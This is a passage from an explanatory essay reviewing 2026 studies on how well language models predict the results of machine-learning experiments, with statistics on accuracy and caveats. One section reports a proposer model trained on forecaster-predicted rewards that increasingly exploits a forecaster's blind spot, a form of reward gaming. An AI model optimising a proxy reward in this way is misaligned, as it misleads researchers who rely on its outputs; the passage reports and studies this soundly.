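Wen and colleagues also gave 45 of the questions to 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Five researchers answered each question, spending about nine minutes each on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 questions (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic gives 60%, but that figure is too high because the team chose the best researchers by their scores on the same questions. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time,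 so the system probably does better than guessing, but its lead over the researchers' majority vote is only seven questions.

Wen and colleagues' hardest test used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, half from an AI agent and half from researchers. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Excluding ties left 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, and the system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas did worse than the existing methods, someone who always chose the existing method might also have scored well.

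Accuracy may be lower on unpublished work. Authors seldom publish a method that loses to the older ones they compare it with, so a forecaster can do well on published results by identifying the authors' own method. Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this. The system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas reduced its accuracy only slightly. They also used a language model to suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. The system's average accuracy was 81% when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. They acknowledge that the system may still rely on misleading features.

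*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas collected from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. Under the same both-orders rule, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 20% before training and 77% after. GPT-5 scored 61% without special training.

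However, the training and test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years, although no idea appeared in both. A model could therefore learn what kind of method tends to win on a particular leaderboard. The pairs also combine results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided. When Mule and colleagues tried 705 pairs from outside NLP, in fields such as speech synthesis, the same trained model scored 46%, the same as GPT-5, and another version of it scored 49%. The small model had beaten GPT-5 by 16 points on the leaderboards it was trained on, but little or none of that lead carried over to new fields.

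That other version also scored highest on Wen and colleagues' test, at 67.5%. Mule and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train it to explain its answers, but the explanations got shorter during training. It sometimes wrote that one idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Its explanations are therefore little help in understanding how it reached its predictions.

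### Choosing between programs before running them

A short description of an idea leaves out many details that affect the result. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the complete code instead. They selected 895 programs that two AI agents had written for 26 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to write the best program for a data problem. They paired programs for the same task and removed pairs whose results were too similar, which left 18,438 comparisons. Because each program appears in many pairs, these comparisons provide much less evidence than 18,438 separate experiments would.

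DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, picked the better program 61.5% of the time when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. The models also received a written report on the data, which could include details such as one category containing only 8.5% of the examples. In another test, on the full set of pairs, DeepSeek scored 56.7% from the code alone and 61.3% with the report. A report on unrelated data did not help, so the improvement came from the report's contents rather than the longer prompt.

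Actually running the programs isn't a perfect guide either. Agents usually hold back part of the training data and score each program on it. Zheng and colleagues found that this validation score picked the program with the better final result 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek's predictions therefore provided about half as much improvement over guessing as a run did:

(61.5 − 50) / (72.2 − 50) ≈ 0.52.

Predicting an experiment's result takes seconds, while running the experiment can take hours. Prediction accuracy could exceed the 72.2% that Zheng and colleagues treat as a probable ceiling. The validation score is itself a noisy test, so a forecaster who understood the data well enough could be more accurate than the score, or could improve on it by combining it with their own judgment.

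If predictions and results follow bell curves, we can convert the accuracy of such choices into a correlation r:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. By this formula, 61.5% corresponds to r ≈ 0.35 and 72.2% to r ≈ 0.64. Both are probably a little high, because the closest pairs are missing. Longer lists also exposed the limits of DeepSeek's judgement. It found the best of five programs 31% of the time, when guessing would find it 20% of the time, and its rank correlation with the true order was about 0.22.

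Zheng and colleagues then built an agent, FOREAGENT, that uses these predictions. It writes ten candidate improvements, compares them in pairs, accepts only comparisons where the model's stated confidence is at least 70%, and runs the winner. They compared it with AIDE, the agent it builds on, on five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit. FOREAGENT reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the time and considered 3.2 times as many candidates, and the share of human contestants it beat was 6% higher.

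A sixfold speed-up is surprisingly large for such a weak predictor. With r = 0.35, the top-ranked of ten candidates should be 0.35 × 1.54 ≈ 0.54 standard deviations better than average, which is about as good as the better of two candidates picked at random. The confidence threshold may have removed many bad choices, since the model was more accurate when it was more confident. Small advantages could also build up over successive rounds. But the true speed-up could be quite different, because there were only five tasks with three runs each.

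*MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what a program will output when it finishes. The training data include failed runs because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, the ones an agent most needs to avoid.

### Predicting the size of a gain

Bansal and colleagues asked for a number instead of a choice. They took eight past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, including naming dog breeds from photographs, spotting abusive comments and predicting New York taxi fares. For each competition, they started from a working program that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes, wrote the code for each and ran it, then proposed two more changes to each of the four new programs, making 12 ideas in all. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for every competition:

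3 models × 8 competitions × 12 ideas = 288 ideas.

After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, Bansal and colleagues had 269 ideas.

Bansal and colleagues asked for an improvement half the time, and otherwise for a change that a competent researcher might propose in good faith but that would probably make the score worse. The descriptions didn't show which kind of change had been requested. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task.

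| Forecaster | R² | Correlation r | Right direction | Slope of predicted on actual change | Average actual change when the model predicts +1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62σ |

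The last column is calculated from R² and the slope, as explained below. By the formula above, Opus would put about 75% of pairs in the right order and Kimi about 62%. If we treat the ideas as independent, the 95% interval for Opus's R² is roughly 0.40 to 0.57. Opus's lead over Fable could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over Kimi almost certainly isn't.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus had predicted about 1.2σ on average. An ideal forecaster with incomplete information would also underestimate the largest changes, because some of them were large for reasons nobody could foresee. If its predictions had a correlation of r with the results, the slope of predicted on actual change would be r². With Opus's correlation, that slope would be 0.49, compared with Opus's actual slope of 0.61.

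A laboratory has the prediction before it has the result, so it needs the slope in the other direction, which is

slope of actual on predicted change = R² / (slope of predicted on actual change).

For Opus this is 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80, so when Opus predicts a gain of 1σ, the laboratory should expect about 0.8σ. Its forecasts are somewhat too large for planning, even though they fall short of the most extreme results.

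Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus reached an R² of 0.94 on abusive comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, and Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task had at most 36 ideas, so a few results can greatly affect R². One task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza will succeed. Fable proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known, which presumably gives away the answer, because a request has a giver only if it succeeded. The change improved the score by 2.75σ. Opus had predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, and Kimi a loss of 0.54σ. That one result accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation on the task.

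Opus also made confident mistakes. Astra, asked to make the dog-breed program worse, proposed making the penalty on large parameters ten times stronger. Opus predicted that this would worsen the score by 1.29σ, but it improved the score by 1σ, so both models were wrong.

To test whether more thinking would help, Bansal and colleagues varied the models' reasoning level, a setting that controls how long a model works before answering. Between the lowest and highest levels, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable and from 0.28 to 0.38 for Astra. It hardly changed for Kimi and GLM. Only Astra's increase was clearly larger than the uncertainty, though Opus's came close.

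They also checked whether models favoured their own ideas. For each idea, they measured how far a model's forecast was above its usual pattern and compared this with the other models' forecasts for the same idea. On average, models were only 0.01σ more optimistic about their own ideas (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ). So an agent that proposes and ranks its own ideas would not necessarily favour them, at least on tasks like these.

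The results also depended little on which model wrote the code. When Fable and Kimi each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results differed by at most 0.25σ for 58 of them. Most of the exceptions were vague ideas, such as using extra data without saying which data, or runs in which one model stopped training too early. Forecasters can therefore predict the results of most of these ideas from a description, although the three best models were more accurate when they could see the code.

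### How far the numbers carry over to AI research

Opus's R² may be higher than it would be in practice, because the test included deliberately bad ideas that a laboratory would not propose. A forecaster who can recognise those ideas will explain a good deal of the variation. Suppose, for example, that the ideas meant to help scored 0.8σ better on average than the ideas meant to hurt. If the two groups were the same size, this difference would account for 0.8²/4 = 0.16 of the total variance. If Opus predicted that part perfectly, its overall R² of 0.49 would mean that it explained 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 of the remaining 0.84, giving an R² of 0.39 within the groups. The 0.8σ figure is invented, and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

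Similarly, someone who knew only what Bansal and colleagues had asked for, and assumed that the proposer had succeeded, would have predicted the direction correctly about 74% of the time. That is better than Kimi and GLM, and only slightly worse than Astra. But many of the ideas meant to help failed, so a laboratory that uses AI to propose ideas would still have many bad ones to sort out.

The competitions are also old and public. Contestants have discussed many of them at length online, and language models train on such text. A model that predicts a gain from adding each taxi ride's distance to the airports might be reasoning about fares, or it might be remembering what contestants tried. The models that wrote the code were not allowed to search the web, but they could still use what they had already learned. Repeating the test on new, private data would help, because a model that had relied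 on memory would do much worse.

Frontier research also differs from these tasks in the size of the available gains and the length of the trials. A program in the middle of a leaderboard can still be improved in large and fairly obvious ways, but a leading laboratory has already made the obvious improvements to its training recipe, so many of the remaining gains are close in size to the random variation between runs. A trial that takes at most 15 minutes is also short enough to run without a forecast. Prediction is most useful for trials that take weeks of computing time, and neither Bansal and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested any of those. Wen and colleagues' 33 unpublished comparisons are closer to real research, but they compare ways of prompting finished models, not ways of training new ones.

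### Forecasts in other sciences

Models have done worse in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, without web access on 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models got between 14% and 26% right, compared with about 20% for specialists in each field. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those and missing all the others would give a score of 10% to 13%, only slightly below the weakest model's score.

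The specialists were much better than the models at knowing when to trust their answers. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a question impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it easy to answer by reasoning. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever their stated confidence. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite for DeepSeek, so models' confidence may be informative in some fields and not in others. The specialists' ratings also predicted which questions the models would get right, which suggests that people could decide which experiments are predictable and use models to predict the results of those.

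Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. Sehwag and colleagues also found that repeating facts the models already knew improved their answers, so part of the difficulty was applying what they knew.

Language models have been much better at predicting the results of survey experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play many imaginary participants, then compared its average answers under the different conditions of each experiment. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted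 and real effects. Squared, this is 0.72, well above Opus's 0.49 on machine-learning ideas. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people, and its correlations stayed high for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. They were lower for 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. The German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that human forecasters also overestimated them.

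Model strength alone cannot explain why GPT-4, an older model, did so well with surveys when newer ones struggled in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of text by people describing their opinions and reactions, which is close to what a survey measures. Machine learning probably falls between surveys and those sciences, because researchers and programmers publish a great deal of code and many results, but much less about ideas that failed.

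### Do stronger models predict better?

In most of these tests, the stronger models made better predictions. Opus, Fable and Astra were all far more accurate than Kimi and GLM. Fine-tuning on Wen and colleagues' pairs raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, while GPT-4.1 reached 77% with the same training. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one large experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the results, GPT-4's had 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 experts had 0.87.

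But stronger models usually also have more knowledge. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it lacked almost three years of AI research that GPT-4.1's training data could have included. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from both better reasoning and newer knowledge. Likewise, Opus may have learned more than Kimi about old Kaggle competitions. A comparison between two models can't show how much reasoning and knowledge each contributed.

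Changing the reasoning level of a single model is a cleaner test, because its knowledge stays the same. Opus's R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49, which means its correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.70. For a laboratory choosing one of 100 ideas, the top pick would then be about as good as the best of 16 random trials, instead of the best of 9. GPT-5 improved from 57.7% to 61.1% on Mule and colleagues' pairs as its reasoning level rose, and DeepSeek improved from 55.9% to 61.3% on Zheng and colleagues' programs when it reasoned before answering. Thinking longer improved these predictions, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but only modestly. It doesn't help every model, since Llama 3.1, a small open model, got slightly worse on Mule and colleagues' pairs when they asked it to reason.

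Zheng and colleagues tested five Qwen models with between 4 billion and about a trillion parameters and found little improvement in accuracy beyond 30 billion. They suggest that these models had seen a lot of code but very little evidence of how it behaves on large datasets. If so, training a larger model on the same kind of text would not solve the problem, and records of experiments and their results might help more. Mule and colleagues' small model improved greatly with such records, but it lost most of its advantage over GPT-5 in unfamiliar fields.

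## Smarter models or more records of past experiments

To separate the effects of reasoning and knowledge, Wang and colleagues had the same models predict the same experiments twice, once without records of past experiments and once with them. They used their archive of 2,653 experiment records, which covers nine settings.

### The same models with and without records

Five of the nine settings involve training ordinary language models with roughly 100 to 200 million parameters. A sixth involves training a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens instead of writing them one after another. The other three are further training on mathematics, further training on programming, and making a finished model answer faster.

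In five of these settings, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 some of the records and asked it to predict the gains of the changes in the rest. They gave the same records to nearest neighbours, a simple method that finds the past changes most similar to the new one and predicts their median gain. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains.

| Setting | Records supplied | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
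|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small OLMo-3 model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Further training on programming | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Making a finished model faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised Opus's correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In the OLMo-3 setting, if we use the rank correlation as r in the selection formula, the top-ranked of 100 ideas would be as good as the best of about 10 random trials without the records and the best of about 50 with them.

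Wang and colleagues then repeated the OLMo-3 test with 13 language models. The models' correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Even the weakest model with records therefore ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest model without them. Raising Opus's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Bansal and colleagues saw a larger benefit from more reasoning but did not test the effect of records.

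These records are the results of experiments. A run in the OLMo-3 setting took about 18 GPU-hours on average, so 320 records took about 5,700 GPU-hours to produce. A laboratory that wants predictions this good would first have to run several hundred experiments or get the results from someone else.

The nearest-neighbours column also suggests that many of the new changes were quite similar to old ones. The method does not reason about how training works, yet it reached 0.78 in the OLMo-3 setting, well above Opus without records. Much of the benefit of the records in that setting could therefore come from looking up similar cases. But Opus, given the same records, did better than nearest neighbours in all five settings, so it was doing more than looking up similar cases.

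### Records from other models

Records would be much more valuable if a laboratory could reuse them for models it has not yet experimented on. Wang and colleagues tested this in the five settings that involve training ordinary language models. Opus read 244 records from four settings and predicted the gains of 71 changes in the fifth. The records did not include the test changes or near-copies of them.

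The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with records from other models. It rose in all five settings, but in two of them the 95% interval for the improvement included zero. The average error in the predicted size of the gain fell by only 7%. Records from other models helped less than records from the same model.

Records of past experiments made the nearest-neighbours method worse than useless in one setting. Variants of Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training, had mostly helped in the other settings, so the method predicted that one such variant would improve the NanoChat model by 0.018 bits per byte. But NanoChat's reference recipe already used Muon, and the variant raised the loss by 0.036. Opus predicted an increase of 0.035 without reading any records.

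A forecaster that reads the reference recipe can avoid this mistake. Lin and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to predict gains from records of several model families. The model gave high scores to a change of the same kind on OLMo-3 and Qwen3 models and very low scores on NanoChat. In real runs, the change improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals and all the Qwen3 proposals that used it, but made NanoChat worse by 0.044 on average.

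### Why better rankings improved the final result by only 15.8%

Wang and colleagues also tested whether records improve research over several rounds, using OLMo-3 changes whose gains they had already measured. In each of eight rounds, the forecaster received 16 new ideas and chose three to test from these and any it had passed over earlier. It saw the results of its earlier choices. When Opus started with 244 records from the same setting, the best gain it found was 15.8% higher than when it started with none. With 244 records from other settings, the best gain was 11.6% higher.

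The improvement is small partly because testing 24 ideas can find a good one even when many predictions are wrong. Under the selection formula's assumptions, testing the 24 highest-ranked of 128 ideas should find one about 2.5 standard deviations above average when r = 0.62, compared with about 2.6 for perfect predictions. The measured difference is larger, perhaps because real gains don't follow a bell curve and Wang and colleagues calculated them relative to the reference recipe, not the average idea. Another reason for the small improvement is that the forecaster that started without records had collected 21 of its own by the last round.

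The results for a single round show the same thing. When Opus picked 3 of 16 changes to the Qwen3 model, it missed 0.0009 bits per byte of the possible gain without records and 0.0002 with records from other models, a 78% reduction. Random choice missed 0.0151 on average, so Opus avoided most of the loss even without records. The remaining 0.0009 was small compared with the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same recipe, which was about 0.005.

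*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better a research agent would do if it always picked the best candidate experiment. The agent had 20 machine-learning tasks and 24 hours on one GPU for each. At every step it wrote 15 candidate programs and ran one. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, it scored 0.684 when it chose at random and 0.711 when a language model ranked the candidates. The researchers also had it run all 15 at every step and keep the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra runs against the time limit. It then scored 0.748, only 9% above random choice.

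The benefit was clearer in the time saved. With the language model's rankings, the agent reached 0.684 in about 15 hours instead of 24. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and ranked the candidates, so the improvement did not come from using a more capable model to rank them.

### What happens when an AI searches for high predictions

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the list of ideas did not depend on the predictions. In practice, an AI might search for ideas with high predicted gains, and the forecaster's mistakes would then matter much more.

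Suppose each prediction equals the true gain plus an independent error, and the gain and the error each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across all ideas, the predictions are neither too high nor too low on average. But the highest of 100 predictions will be about √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5 on average, while the true gain of that idea will average half as much, about 1.8. The highest of 10,000 predictions will average about 5.4, and the true gain about 2.7. Searching more ideas therefore finds better ones but also increases the overestimate. A researcher who knows how large the errors are can correct for this by halving the predictions.

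Errors about a particular kind of idea are more dangerous. Imagine that an AI proposes 100 kinds of change equally often. A forecaster predicts 99 of them correctly, with gains between −1 and 1, but predicts a gain of 2 for the last kind, which actually has a gain of −2. Its average error is 4/100 = 0.04, which looks excellent. Then someone trains the AI to propose changes with high predicted gains, until 80% of its proposals are of that last kind. The average error is now 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the average true gain is at best

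0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.4.

The forecaster has not changed, but the AI now mostly proposes the one kind of change that it gets wrong.

Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to propose better ideas. To avoid testing every proposal, they had GPT-6 Sol use 100 real experiment records to predict each proposal's gain, and they used the predictions as rewards. They scaled the predicted gains to make different models comparable, limited extreme values, penalised repeated or unworkable proposals, and gave a bonus for less common kinds of change.

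In one version of the training, GPT-6 Sol had the same 100 records throughout. In the other, Lin and colleagues paused three times to run some of the proposals it had rated highest, 100 in total, and added the results to its records. To check the predictions, they ran four proposals in each of 60 research situations kept out of the training.

With a fixed set of records of past experiments, GPT-6 Sol initially put 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order, but this fell to 37%, worse than guessing, in an extended training run. With new records, including a fourth batch in the extended run, its accuracy never fell below 61%. The two versions led to different proposals, so Lin and colleagues also had GPT-6 Sol score identical proposals with the old records and the new ones. Late in training, it ordered 46% of pairs correctly with the old records and 61% with the new.

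Much of the trouble on NanoChat came from one bad idea, which was to change how much text the model processes before each update to its parameters. None of the original records covered this change. GPT-6 Sol predicted between 0.7 and 1.25 for it on the reward scale, while the true value was about −1.46. Both versions of the proposer initially used the change in about 30% of their NanoChat proposals. In the version with fixed records, that share rose to 79%. In the other version, Lin and colleagues ran seven proposals that used the change, and five made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then predicted −1.66, and the share eventually fell to 8%.

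The choice of which proposals to run also mattered. When they picked the same number at random instead of taking the most highly rated, the trained AI's average gain fell from 0.0171 to 0.0108 bits per byte. One of the random runs replaced part of an OLMo-3 model's attention mechanism and happened to reduce the loss by 1.4%. After reading this result, GPT-6 Sol began to favour the change for other OLMo-3 models, where it raised the loss by 0.0164 on average. An accurate record can still lead to bad predictions if it comes from an unusual case.

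### What the trained proposer achieved

On ordinary language models, the trained AI's proposals had an average gain of 0.0171, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's. But 39% of the trained AI's proposals across the four families of ordinary models made the model worse, while only 8% did on diffusion models.

A high failure rate can be acceptable when the successes are large. With 300 experiment records to read, GPT-6 Sol made fewer harmful proposals (30%), but its average gain was only 0.0062. A laboratory that can test several proposals and keep the best would often prefer the trained AI's riskier ones.

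However, the trained AI's lead depends heavily on the Qwen3 family, which made up 12 of the 60 situations but contributed about 79% of its average gain. Without Qwen3, its average gain was 0.0044, compared with at most 0.0031 for the other methods. On average, its proposals made NanoChat slightly worse, and GPT-6 Sol with records did better in all 17 NanoChat situations. Across all 60 situations, the trained AI beat GPT-6 Sol with records only about 52% of the time.

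Records also helped less reliably with proposing ideas than with predicting results. With 100, 150 or 200 records, GPT-6 Sol's proposals for ordinary models made them slightly worse on average, though its proposals without records had helped on average. The untrained Qwen model's proposals improved with 300 records, from an average loss of 0.0079 to an average gain of 0.0040. But when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it directly on those 300 experiments, it did worse than before.

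Training on predicted gains transferred better. Lin and colleagues repeated the training without any Qwen3 experiments, and the resulting AI averaged a gain of 0.054 on Qwen3 models. GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.022 when it read records from the other model families. This is encouraging evidence that an AI can learn something general about choosing changes, but it comes from only two Qwen3 models and 12 research situations.

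### Correcting the forecaster with a few real runs

A separate experiment also found that predicted results work best with some real ones mixed in. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained small AI agents to write programs for Kaggle competitions. An untrained copy of the same model predicted each program's score, so the agents were not learning from a stronger model. Yang and colleagues describe the prediction as

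predicted score = real score + bias + noise.

Noise varies randomly and tends to average out, although it slows learning. Bias is a consistent error, such as always overrating a certain kind of program. The paper proves, under some assumptions about the training, an upper limit on how far the agent's final performance can fall short of the best possible. The limit includes a term that grows with the square of the bias and doesn't shrink with more training.

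The larger agent, with 9 billion parameters, initially scored better than 9.6% of human contestants on average across one set of new competitions. Training on real runs raised this to 18.8% and took 1,174 GPU-hours. Training only on predicted scores raised it to 16.1% and took 330 GPU-hours. Training on predictions therefore produced about 71% of the improvement from real runs in 28% of the computing time, even though the agent had no archive of past experiments to consult.

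Yang and colleagues then ran about 10% of the programs as well as predicting their scores. They fitted a curve that converts predicted scores into realistic ones, and gave the real runs more weight when the predictions were less accurate. The agent reached 21.6% in 349 GPU-hours. It reached only 16.8% when the real scores were mixed in without these corrections, so the result depended on the corrections as well as the real runs. Their theory explains why the corrected training could approach the results of real runs, but not why it should do better, so its lead of 2.8 points may be partly luck.

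The curve can change the size of the predicted scores but, unlike Lin and colleagues' method, can't reverse their order. If a forecaster rates a harmful change above a helpful one, as GPT-6 Sol did on NanoChat, the curve can at most make the two scores equal. To reverse their order, the forecaster has to learn something about the changes themselves.

### Half a million old runs, or five minutes of new ones

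*MLE-World* tests how much a small model can learn from a large archive of past experiments. Its 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 497,056 programs that AI agents had run on 17 Kaggle competitions. For new programs in the same competitions, an AI judge found that the model's predicted output agreed with the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training. Copying the output of the most similar old program was right only 28.0% of the time, so the small model had learned to do more than match new programs to similar old ones.

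On three competitions left out of its training, however, the small model's accuracy fell to 53.3%, while DeepSeek scored 42.1%. The small model's lead shrank from 37 points to 11. Training on hundreds of thousands of programs still helped on unfamiliar tasks, but much of the benefit was specific to the competitions it was trained on.

The small model tended to be more accurate when it was more confident. In *MLE-World*, an agent used predictions to choose between programs, and ran the chosen program only if the model was unsure or predicted a new best score. This reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40% compared with running every chosen program, without clearly harming the results. Run times remained hard to predict, and the model was least accurate on programs that ran out of time.

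Foster and colleagues found that a little new evidence about the actual candidates can help more than a better model. In a separate test, they showed language models pairs of programs and asked which would lead to the better result after further improvements. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 64.7% to 67.4% of the time. Combining their reasoning raised accuracy to 69.4%. GPT-5 also did better when it could see more earlier results or reason for longer.

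GPT-5 was then allowed to run small trial versions of the programs on a GPU before choosing. It was right 78.5% of the time with five minutes of trials and 84.0% with four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares would see this as a better reasoner finding a faster test, while Sourbut would point out that the test is still an experiment. Designing the short trials took some skill. Using less of the data made them less reliable, and removing the schedule that lowers the learning rate often made the forecasts much worse.

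### What the models contribute

Wang and colleagues conclude that a lack of relevant records limits predictions more than a lack of reasoning does. Their results fit Sourbut's claim that research taste comes from experience, but they also show large differences between models. Without records, the best of the 13 models had a correlation almost 1 higher than the worst, whereas adding records raised the best model's correlation by about 0.28. The worst model, with a correlation of −0.36, tended to rank good changes below bad ones, so even without records the better models had a lot of useful information that it lacked.

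The models also differed in how well they used the same records. In the OLMo-3 setting, the weakest model with records, Mistral Large 3, had a correlation of 0.64, while nearest neighbours, which copies the results of similar past changes, had 0.78. The strongest model reached 0.90. A capable model and a good archive therefore seem to make each other more useful, and a laboratory would lose a lot if it lacked either one.

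A model without records still has some experience, because its training text probably includes reports of other people's experiments. Reasoning effort is also an imperfect substitute for intelligence, because Opus at its highest setting has more time to think but doesn't gain the better concepts that a smarter model might have.

The kinds of experiment also limit the conclusions. Wang and colleagues compared the 13 models in only one setting, with a model of about 100 million parameters, and many of the changes resembled ones in the records. Lin and colleagues' AI mostly combined and adjusted mechanisms from a library the researchers had prepared. Records should be more useful for familiar changes like these than for an idea as new as the Transformer was in 2017. The two papers also share eight authors, so their results are not fully independent.

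None of the studies tested a model far more capable than those available in 2026. In the OLMo-3 setting, Opus needed up to 320 records to raise its correlation from 0.62 to 0.90. A much more intelligent model might reach the same correlation with 30 records, or with none, by working out why each change helps or harms. The improvement from the weakest models to Opus makes this plausible. But GPT-6 Sol, one of the stronger models of its time, expected a harmful change to NanoChat to help until it saw the results of seven real runs.

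## Judging research directions

In the tests by Lin and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, a single training run was enough to measure the gain from each change. A laboratory also has to choose research directions, meaning which questions to work on for months or years and what general approach to take. A bad choice can waste more work than any single failed experiment. By LeCun's account, researchers neglected neural networks for over ten years because they preferred methods with mathematical guarantees. Ranking small changes to those methods well would not have corrected that mistake.

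Research directions are hard to score because results can take years to arrive, and a good idea can fail because the people who tried it made mistakes or gave up early. A project can also miss its target and still produce a useful explanation, so no single measure captures its value. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, checking whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers, whether it can predict which papers others will cite, or whether its choices look good in hindsight. But experts can share a mistaken view, citations partly reflect fashion, and a choice that turned out well may have been lucky.

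### Agreeing with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, for example on detecting when a model is being deceptive. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

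At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when a researcher was strongly confident in their preference after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these 92 pairs. Because these pairs are clear-cut, researchers agree on them much more than they do on proposals in general.

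It is also not the highest score a model could get. If two researchers each recognise the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

This equals 0.77 when a is about 0.87, so a model that always picked the better proposal would match about 87% of the labels. "Better" here only means the proposal that researchers tend to prefer, because nobody carried out the projects.

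The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and none of the others was clearly above chance. Even Fable's score could be luck. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score on average

50 + 1.84 × 5.2 ≈ 60%.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs involve only 50 different proposals. But Fable's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. Random guessing would be unlikely to produce these improvements, although both comparisons use the same pairs.

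Fable may also have partly misunderstood the task. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same answers, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

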